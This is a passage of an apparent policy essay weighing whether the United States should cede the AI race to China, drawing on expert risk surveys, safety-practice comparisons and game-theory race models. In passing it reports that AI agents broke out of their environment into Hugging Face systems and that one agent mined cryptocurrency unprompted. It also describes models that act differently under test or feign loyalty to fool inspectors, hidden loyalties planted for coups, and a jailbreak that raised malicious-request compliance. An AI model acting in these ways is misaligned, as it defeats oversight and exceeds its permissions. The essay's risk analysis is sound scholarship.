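| Lock-in likely | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Worked example | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A reasonable range for b_D is therefore about 0.4 to 0.8. The example's 0.2 amounts to certainty of lock-in, which is too pessimistic given how little interest China has shown in ruling Americans. A value nearer the top row makes sense for people who expect the American nuclear arsenal to survive, and one nearer the third row makes sense for people who expect China to disarm the United States.

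The last column uses a d of 0.3 and the example's assumption that ceding halves the chance of losing control of AI. If ceding did not reduce that chance, it would result in a loss of 0.09 even in the middle view.

### An American lead could also end badly

The comparison so far has assumed that Americans would stay free in an American-led outcome, but they might not. The argument that AI removes the need for human enforcers applies as much to an American president or chief executive as to the Party.

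Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a small group could seize power even in an established democracy. An AI workforce could be loyal to one person, developers could hide secret loyalties in systems that the army or government later adopts, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies. A forum post announcing *AI-enabled coups* rates the danger as comparable in importance to AI takeover, and suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

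Forethought's note on world government expresses particular concern about private companies. By default, a company's AGI would answer to the chief executive or to the board and largest shareholders, and corporate boards were not designed to govern a country. The note argues that a project run by several democratic governments with fixed voting shares would be better, because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian.

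American democracy is also weaker than it was. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, which it had been for over 50 years. They describe a rapid concentration of power in the presidency and rate Congress's ability to constrain the president at its lowest level in more than a century. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* reports that the country fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 in V-Dem's ranking. Freedom House found a smaller decline. In *Freedom in the World 2026*, it lowered the American score from 84 to 81 out of 100 and still counted the country as free, although it says no other free country had a larger drop. V-Dem's experts find that American elections have so far remained stable, and they rate China among the least democratic countries. The gap between the two systems is still wide, but Americans can't assume that it will stay that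 wide under a government with transformative AI.

This changes b because b is measured on a scale where the average American-led outcome is 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an American lead ends in domestic autocracy, and that Americans would then lose half of what they value. The average American-led outcome is then worth 95% of a free one, and dividing the middle b_D of 0.66 by 0.95 raises it to 0.69.

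An indecisive Chinese lead could matter more here, since it is the likelier result of ceding. If American plotters could do just as much with older or foreign AI, the risk of autocracy would be the same under both policies, and b_N would stay at 0.95. If ceding halved the risk, b_N would rise, possibly above 1:

| Chance that an American lead ends in autocracy | b_D | b_N if ceding halves that chance | Cost of ceding, same chance either way | Cost of ceding, chance halved |
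|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 1.03 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

Ceding the race may not reduce the risk of autocracy at all. A halt would keep the strongest systems out of the hands of American companies and officials, at least for a time. But the government would need a lot of power over the AI industry to enforce a halt, and a president could misuse that power. Existing models are also already useful for surveillance. A 10% to 30% chance of autocracy under an American lead seems defensible, though no forecast supports a precise figure.

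### If everyone counts

An observer who gives every person equal weight would count some of these losses differently. Profits that move from American companies to Chinese ones aren't a loss to the world. Nearly three-quarters of the world's people already live in autocracies by V-Dem's count, and an American lead would not necessarily free them. The Party would probably still govern China under an American lead unless Washington used that lead to overthrow it, so Chinese citizens might live under automated repression whichever country came first.

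The two outcomes would differ most for people in other countries, including Taiwan. Anthropic says China's exports of surveillance technology have already helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent, and Chinese leadership in AI could make those tools far better. The survey's prices are a questionable measure of the harm of losing elections. They put that harm lower in China than in America, but people who have grown up with censorship may not know what they are missing.

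Future generations change the answer more. Suppose, for illustration, that a year under Beijing's rule is worth half as much as a free year. An American with 40 years left to live cares how much of that time the rule lasts, while an observer who counts the next 1,000 years equally cares about the whole period:

| Chance each year that the rule ends | Value to an American with 40 years left | Value over 1,000 years |
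|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The American loses a lot in every row. For the observer, a tyranny that lasts about 50 years is a small loss compared with extinction, and only near-permanent lock-in is a large one. An American could reasonably want to know how Beijing would treat the present generation, but an observer who counts the future should mostly try to find out whether its rule could ever end. The observer might also value a locked-in year at much less than half a free one, because people who can't question their rulers may never discover what those rulers have got wrong.

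Forethought suggests judging long-run outcomes by the proportional increase in the number of people with a say. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while extending the government to all eight billion multiplies it by only another 80. By this measure, a coalition of democracies captures most of the benefit of including everyone, and an American dictator would be as bad as a Chinese one. For an impartial observer, the case against ceding therefore depends heavily on the United States staying a democracy after it wins. Americans share that reason and have another, because even a bad American government would probably care more about them than Beijing would.

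## How ceding changes the chance of losing control of AI

Safety is the main thing the United States could gain by ceding. The worked example assumes that ceding halves the chance of loss of control, from 20% (r_S) to 10% (r_C), and many of the results so far depend on that assumption. Researchers have often estimated the general danger, which gives some guidance on r_S. No survey seems to cover how the danger would change if the United States stopped, so estimating r_C requires working out how an American exit would affect the remaining developers.

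### What experts say about the danger

The best-known survey comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which a journal published in its final form in October 2025. In October 2023 they contacted researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. Some of the respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each of them saw one of three versions of the question:

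| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version is the closest to r_S. Its mean is almost exactly the 20% used in the worked example, and its median is half that, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The mean is the better choice for someone who gives every respondent's opinion equal weight, though someone who suspects that the highest figures were careless might prefer the median.

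The answers are somewhat inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the group asked about losing control gave a median twice as high as the group asked about all of them. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey's framing for promoting the idea that AI threatens human existence.

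The survey is also three years old. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within 27 years. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof of one of the seven in September 2026. Researchers who expected to have decades to make AI safe might now give a higher probability of disaster.

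Newer surveys have mostly not asked researchers how likely a loss of control is. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Tech Brew (2025) says it was conducted in the summer of 2024, and that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI while only 9% saw more risks. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that existential threats were not the main answer when researchers were asked what worried them most. But a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still think there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI.

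American officials are worried too. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarizes a survey run from April to July 2026, in which over half of the respondents put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they consider acceptable. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

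Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Researchers like these know the systems well, but many of them went into safety research because they were already worried.

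Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the first version of the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from what people have written, so their answers are closer to a summary of the human debate than to new evidence.

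### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement comes from people estimating different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. That estimate leaves out a future in which people survive but AI holds all the power. Amodei's widely quoted estimate of 10 to 25% covers more than r_S, because he also counted catastrophes that people and governments might cause by misusing AI.

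Lists of such figures need careful reading because they can give different numbers for the same person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 10 to 20%. Hinton has given both figures, and he says the higher one is his own guess, which he lowers because other experts disagree.

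Results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees of a Harvard event on the subject a similar question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%.

But much of the disagreement is real. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. It describes two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an international report in which some experts call loss of control within several years implausible and others call it likely. Neither camp can prove the other wrong because there are no past cases.

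These figures only approximate r_S, which assumes that the United States stays in the race. Someone who expects governments to step in when AI becomes dangerous will give a lower number than they would for an unchecked race. Low, middle and high values of 5%, 20% and 50% cover most informed opinion, but not the views of people who are nearly certain either way.

### Less competition

If racing makes developers careless, removing the American ones should lower the chance of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a race takes time and money away from alignment research. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly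 at full speed for much longer.

Much of this pressure comes from other American companies. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic that month, blamed a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. A halt by the United States alone would end that race. But the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also compete with each other, and they would then be competing for first place in the world.

Fewer developers also means fewer chances for something to go wrong. If five American and five Chinese companies each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one of them did would be 18%. If the American companies stopped, it would fall to just under 10%, which is close to the halving in the worked example.

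The chances are unlikely to be independent, however. Companies in both countries use similar methods, and if those methods don't work on very powerful systems, the first company to build one will lose control of it, whichever country the company is in. An American exit would then change little except when this happens. Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. An American exit would help a lot if that developer is one of the less careful American companies, but it would not remove a Chinese developer.

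The remaining developers may not all be Chinese, either. In a CFR survey of 350 experts, 54% expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread to dozens of states and other groups by 2035. The more it spreads, the less any one country can reduce the risk of losing control by stopping.

### More time, and who could use it

In the middle case, an American exit would add 18 months, about as long as Amodei wants for extra safety work. Hubinger says Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

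At first, American researchers could study the strongest models in the world, because China would need about six months to match them. They might also have more help, since engineers who had been making models more capable would need other work. Once Chinese models pulled ahead, Americans would have less and less access to the strongest models.

Some safety problems appear only in more capable models. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Researchers with only weaker models might never see the next such problem, let alone solve it. American researchers could study Chinese models if Chinese companies kept publishing the weights, but those companies are moving away from open release. Funding would also be a problem, because companies now fund much of the best safety research with money they earn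 or raise by building frontier models.

American research could still make Chinese AI safer. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Chinese developers might be more willing to accept help from people who were no longer competing with them. But they would still have to want the help, and methods that worked on an older American model might fail on a newer Chinese one.

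A delay could also make the transition to transformative AI more sudden. Companies would keep buying chips for existing models, so the first developer to reach transformative AI could run many more copies at once and would have less time to notice mistakes.

### Safety practice in the two countries

After an American exit, the developers at the frontier would work under different rules and habits. The two countries compared roughly like this in 2025 and 2026:

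| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Detailed ones from the leading companies | Few detailed ones |
| Independent testing | Before and after release | Mostly after release |
| Binding rules | State laws on testing and disclosure | National rules, mainly about content |
| Power to stop a project | Considerable, but open to legal challenge | Very strong |
| Openness about incidents | Several detailed reports | Occasional research papers |
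| Model weights | Strongest models closed | Many strong models open |

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, graded AI companies on safety in December 2025. The three highest grades all went to American companies, but they were mediocre. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI.

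Tests show a clear gap between Chinese and American models in safeguards against misuse. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. This result provides little evidence about whether a model would escape human control. One theory is that training models to evade political questions makes them better at deception, but there is no good evidence for it so far. In one comparison of open models, China's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while OpenAI's two small open models had rates of 47% and 59%.

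American law mostly makes the dangers of AI more visible. According to Astral Codex Ten, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so, and both protect employees who report violations. The California law took effect in January 2026, and the New York law follows in January 2027. Neither gives officials a general power to approve or forbid training runs.

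Since 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of many generative AI services and register them with the government before offering them to the public. But the reviews concentrate on models' output, especially about politics, and don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research. A lab could therefore lose control of an AI that was building its successor long before any official had reason to examine it. A national safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks, but companies don't have to follow it.

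Beijing is better placed than Washington to stop a company once it decides to. In 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The next year, the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a huge industry within months. Washington can also act quickly, as when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in 2026. But an American company can sue, lobby Congress and wait for the next election.

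The United States has a clearer advantage in openness. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR published an independent investigation. This openness is partly voluntary, as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios in September that the company still had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Chinese developers also sometimes disclose problems. A team linked to Alibaba reported that an agent had begun using its training computers to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, but the disclosure came in a research paper about how the team had built the agent.

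Releasing a model's weights can both raise and lower the risk of losing control of AI. Nobody can recall an open model after it turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards. But outsiders can examine it without the developer's permission. If Chinese companies took the lead and closed their models, the world would lose that scrutiny when it was most needed.

Taken together, American practice is moderately better at finding problems, and the Chinese state is better at acting on problems it knows about.

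### Would the Party stop an AI that threatened it?

One argument holds that a Chinese lead would be safer because the Party's obsession with power would drive it to prevent a takeover by AI. The argument builds on remarks by Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics. A party that tolerates no rivals would treat an AI it couldn't control as a rival. It would see what Anthropic calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" as something like a foreign invasion. The Party apparently plans to place officials in AI companies and government agencies to watch for systems that resist control, and it could shut one down without winning a vote or a lawsuit.

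Ceding would strengthen this argument, because a government with no serious rival could stop a dangerous project and still be first. In a close race, it might keep the project going for fear of losing.

China has already put other goals ahead of rapid AI progress. It has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington now allows it to buy, to build up its own chip industry. Its courts have sided with workers whose employers replaced them with AI. These decisions suggest that Beijing would accept slower progress for a good reason, though they don't show that it would recognize loss of control in time.

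The usual reply is that officials in such systems hide bad news. Soviet officials concealed the seriousness of the Chernobyl accident from the public while the reactor was still burning. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. A Chinese engineer who saw alarming behavior in a model would have to report it to a manager whose career might depend on that model. If the manager did nothing, the engineer could be imprisoned for going to the press. An American engineer could go to the press, and in California would have some legal protection against retaliation.

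Even if every official is honest, the most dangerous AI might fool them by appearing perfectly loyal. If it could tell when inspectors were testing it, it could give them the answers they wanted, and the Party might then trust it with censorship, policing and weapons. American inspectors could make the same mistake, but more outside researchers would be checking their work.

The Party's fear of rivals is an advantage if there are clear warning signs before AI becomes uncontrollable, but much less of one if the signs are subtle or only one company sees them.

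### Can the United States spend its lead on safety?

The opposing argument is that staying ahead can make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues that a healthy lead gives the United States "room to maneuver", because it can "cash in" part of the lead by doing extra alignment work when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Amodei said in his ChinaTalk interview that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He admitted that the plan might be futile, but thought that neither country would slow down if they were level.

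If this is right, ceding would give up time that a careful leader could have used. But the lead is much smaller than the one Amodei imagined when he proposed using a quarter of it. A quarter of the public gap of three to eight months would be between three weeks and two months.

A lead over China also doesn't give a company time to pause if its nearest competitor is American. If OpenAI stopped for two months, Anthropic could overtake it, however far behind the Chinese companies were. Amodei answers that one law can bind all the American companies at once. That is true, and it is the strongest part of his case, but Congress has passed no such law. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Bessent said "We can't pause" in September 2026.

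The companies have a poor record of slowing down voluntarily. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company agreed. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The employees who called for pacing in July included senior executives, and they asked Washington to help build the means of slowing down if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They probably would not have needed to ask if their employers could slow down by themselves.

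One partial exception is that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident. But in early September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a "generational leap" toward AGI, and within a week it had announced results from a stronger model. Anthropic was also cautious in giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but this delayed the use of a model it had already built.

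So the United States has an option it has barely used, but still could. The alarm of 2026 might lead to a law, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that visible American concern about safety would give cautious people in China more room to argue for safety too. Anyone who expects this would use a lower r_S and see less to gain from ceding.

### Low, middle and high values

A rough estimate can start from r_S and multiply it by a factor for each effect of ceding. A factor below 1 means that the effect lowers the risk. The factors are judgments, and the table uses an r_S of 0.2:

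| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less racing | × 0.95 | × 0.8 | × 0.7 |
| Later frontier | × 1 | × 0.85 | × 0.7 |
| Weaker Western safety research | × 1.2 | × 1.1 | × 1 |
| Chinese companies and government in the lead | × 1.3 | × 1.15 | × 1 |
| r_C | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| r_S − r_C | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Cost of ceding if b_D is 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Cost of ceding if b_D is 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

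In the low case, ceding makes loss of control more likely. China reaches transformative AI only three months later than the Americans would have, its companies race each other almost as hard as before, and their managers hide the warning signs. The United States also gives up a lead that it would eventually have used for safety.

The high case uses the worked example's assumption that ceding halves the risk. For that to happen, ceding would have to bring a delay of several years and actually ease competition, and Chinese developers would have to be as careful as the American ones they replace. The Party's willingness to stop dangerous projects would also have to make up for its poorer access to honest information. These conditions are all possible, but it is a lot to expect them all to hold at once.

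In the middle case, ceding reduces the risk of losing control by only about three percentage points, because weaker research and less careful developers cancel more than half of the benefit from extra time and less racing. This case seems the most reasonable starting point, and it makes ceding look considerably worse than the worked example does. With b_D at 0.66, for instance, ceding brings a loss of 0.06 instead of breaking even.

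The size of the difference also depends on r_S:

| r_S | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 20% | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 50% | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The same factors may not suit every level of risk. People who put r_S at 75% or higher often believe that nobody is close to knowing how to control superintelligence. If they are right, an 18-month delay or a different group of companies would change little, and every factor should be closer to 1. Ceding would help most if the danger is serious and a few more years of careful work would remove much of it.

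## What game models say about stopping while a rival continues

In the middle case, an American exit makes loss of control slightly less likely, partly because the remaining companies would race less. Such an estimate depends on an assumption about how China would respond. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to calculate a rival's best response instead of assuming it. Most formal models of the AI race address whether two countries could slow down together, but their equations also cover what happens when only one does.

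### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so they both talk, although both would be better off if neither did. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither hunter wants to leave for a rabbit while the other is helping with the stag, and neither wants to hunt the stag alone and catch nothing.

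Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma will break an agreement to stop unless they expect to be punished for breaking it. In a stag hunt, they will keep the agreement if they trust each other. In both games, a country that stops while its rival continues gets its worst possible result.

Most of this work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the teams know how capable their rivals are, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the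 enmity cuts that chance to 20%. Teams in the model cannot drop out, so it shows how carefully they would race but not what would happen if one ceded.

### RAND's model

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. Exactly one of them will build it. This first mover gets A, and the other country gets B, its share of the benefits once the technology spreads. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the catastrophic risks. Each has a 50% chance of being first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x.

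These are one country's expected payoffs:

| Its own choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Acceleration | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Subtracting one entry from the other in the right-hand column gives the price of being cautious while the rival accelerates:

Cost of caution = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The catastrophic loss c cancels out because the rival's acceleration causes it anyway. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, for example, caution means a loss of 0.2 × 80 = 16, whether c is 1 or 1,000. Ceding completely means setting x to 0, just outside the range the model allows, and the loss is then 40.

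If the rival is cautious, the better choice depends on c, because accelerating adds 16 to a country's expected payoff and subtracts c. When c is 10, accelerating is better by 6, so both countries accelerate and each expects 50 instead of the 60 it would expect if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country does better by staying cautious as long as its rival does, and the game is a stag hunt.

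The result for ceding depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If two accelerating countries create more danger than one, a country gains by exiting fully when the difference in expected harm between the two cases is larger than 0.5(A − B), which is 40 in the example.

They also repeat the game, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then, both countries earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. Suppose acceleration is better by 6, as when c is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country stays cautious only if caution raises its ordinary returns by at least 0.67 per round. If the chance is 50%, caution has to raise them by at least 6. Restraint therefore gets harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. Threatening to accelerate forever if a rival cheats can help,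 but a country that has dismantled its own program can't make that threat, which is another reason to prefer a reversible halt to a permanent one.

### When a leading country should pause

Roussel and colleagues find that a country can sometimes benefit from pausing alone. With the same payoffs as before (1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for loss of control), each country can expect

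P_win × (s_own − (1 − s_own)C) + P_lose × (s_rival(1 − W) − (1 − s_rival)C)

The winner's safety level, s, is the chance that people keep control of its AI. A country that races has an s of 0.85, so if it wins, it has a 15% risk of losing control of its AI. A country that pauses to work on safety has an s of 1. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on σ, which measures how unpredictable the contest is. Pausing while a rival races is equivalent to giving up 0.15 of capability.

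The leading country should pause against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P_lose − 1

where B = (1 − s)/σ, and P_lose is its chance of losing if both countries make the same choice. This B measures the advantage from racing and has nothing to do with the B in RAND's model.

With s at 0.85, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5. If the countries are level, P_lose is 0.5 and loss of control has to be about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If the leading country is ahead by 0.2, P_lose falls to 12% and loss of control has to be only about 1.4 times as bad. The paper's other formulas give the thresholds for the remaining cases:

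| Country's position | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | None | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A lead helps so much because pausing reduces the danger only when the pausing country still wins. If the countries start level, the one that pauses wins 18% of the time, and the total risk falls from 15% to about 12%. If it starts 0.2 ahead, it is still slightly ahead after giving up 0.15, wins 62% of the time, and reduces the risk to under 6%. This supports Amodei's condition that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead.

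On the scale used for b, the condition no longer depends on W and C separately. Pausing while the rival races is the better choice if b is above 0.90 when the countries are level, or above 0.57 when the United States has a lead of 0.2. In the worked example b is 0.725, so the United States should pause if it has that lead and race if the countries are level. Nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.2 represents.

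The thresholds also depend on the other inputs. For countries that are level, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 8.9 to 2.2, because the handicap matters less in a less predictable race. If pausing were just as slow but still left a 5% risk, the threshold would rise to nearly 14.

None of this supports ceding, because a country that leaves the race can't win. Setting its chance of winning to zero and leaving the rival's safety at 0.85 makes racing better by

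P_win × s × W

where P_win is its chance of winning if both race. The cost C has disappeared again. With W at 1, ceding costs about 0.43 if the countries are level and 0.75 if the country that cedes was 0.2 ahead, where a safe win is worth 1. So a lead makes pausing cheaper and leaving more expensive. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but their model gives little encouragement to anyone who wants the United States to stop alone.

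### The suicide region

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion with a model that first appeared in December 2025. It covers the end of a race, when either country could deploy AGI and the only question is which one does it first. Deployment costs I and produces an AI worth V if people keep control of it, which has probability π. The follower gets a share S of that value. If people lose control, both countries suffer a loss of D:

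Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A country would rather lead than follow when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). D does not appear in this condition because both countries suffer it equally. But deployment is worth its risks only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), a threshold that rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

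Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 200 and S is 0. The region then runs from 12.5 to 62.5. If V is 50, each country rushes to deploy an AI that both would prefer nobody deployed, and the expected payoff is −10 for the leader and −40 for the follower. Doubling D raises the top of the region to 112.5 but doesn't change the bottom. Greater danger therefore doesn't slow the countries down, but it makes going ahead worse for both.

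Tan also argues that "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable accidents, would not stop the race, since the winner would still take everything. A developer who believes its own AI is safer than the rival's has an extra reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

Saviour premium = D × (π_self − π_rival)

If D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 200 and the developer thinks it is ten percentage points less likely than its rival to cause one, leading is worth another 20 to it. This extra value grows with D, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe have the most reason to rush, provided they trust themselves more than they trust their rivals. Tan cites Amodei's argument for staying at the frontier as an example.

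The result depends heavily on S being close to zero. If the follower received 30% of the value, the bottom of the region would rise from 12.5 to about 31. If it received half, neither country would gain anything by being first. Americans would probably share in many of the benefits of Chinese AI unless China's lead became decisive, so an S of zero is too low for most of the outcomes considered here.

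Tan also assumes that both countries are about to deploy and that each expects the other to go ahead regardless. RAND's model allows a different outcome because it describes an earlier stage, when both countries are still choosing a pace and might hold back. At that stage, mutual caution can be stable if a catastrophe would be harmful enough.

### Would an American exit change what China does?

In each of these models, apart from any savings on development costs, quitting the race completely while the rival continues benefits a country only if it makes the rival safer or makes transformative AI less likely to be built. Quitting could also help if coming second were better than coming first, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for later work. Otherwise, the danger is the same whether the country stays or quits, and quitting only gives up its chance to win.

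But the formulas for ceding hold the rival's behavior fixed, and the models suggest it would change. In RAND's model, countries accept extra danger only to improve their chances of being first. If the United States dropped out, China would be first whether or not it accelerated, so it would do better to slow down and get A instead of A − c. The United States would then get B with no loss from catastrophe. If A is 100, B is 20 and c is above 40, ceding would be better for the United States than a race in which both countries accelerate.

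The same reasoning applies to the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a Chinese government that was certain to win would choose full safety. The United States would then gain by leaving the race if C were above 2.8 when the countries are level, or above 5 when the United States is ahead by 0.2. No value of C is high enough under the fixed-behavior formulas.

This is the best theoretical case for ceding, but it depends on several doubtful assumptions. One is that China is a single player, when its companies would still be racing each other. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a winner can be careful only if it is well ahead of its nearest rival. With an enmity of 0.2 between Chinese companies and a lead of 0.05, the winner's safety would be only 0.25, even with no Americans in the race. Beijing could change that by merging the projects or setting one speed limit for all of them.

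China would also have to believe that the United States would not resume development. A reversible halt protects the United States by letting it restart if things go badly, but it gives China a reason to hurry before then. A permanent exit would remove both that reason and the protection.

Most importantly, the models assume that a developer who isn't in a hurry knows how to make AI safe. Tan does include time for research, with the chance of keeping control given by

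π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly it succeeds. If two years of research gives an 80% chance of success, another 18 months raises it to 94%. The middle case has the same delay, but it lowers the risk of losing control by only three percentage points, because it also allows for weaker safety research and less careful developers. It is closer to what an exit would probably achieve than Tan's formula, which assumes that all the waiting time goes into equally productive safety research.

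An exit could also help by making it less likely that anyone builds AGI. RAND's model rules this out by assuming that one of the countries will succeed. If we instead allow for a world without AGI, valued at 0, and China builds AGI dangerously with probability k after an American exit, then with the same A and B, racing is worth 60 − c to Americans and ceding is worth k(20 − c). If c is 80, ceding is better only when k is below one-third. If c is 200, ceding is better when k is below 78%, so an exit doesn't have to discourage China as much when the catastrophe would be worse.

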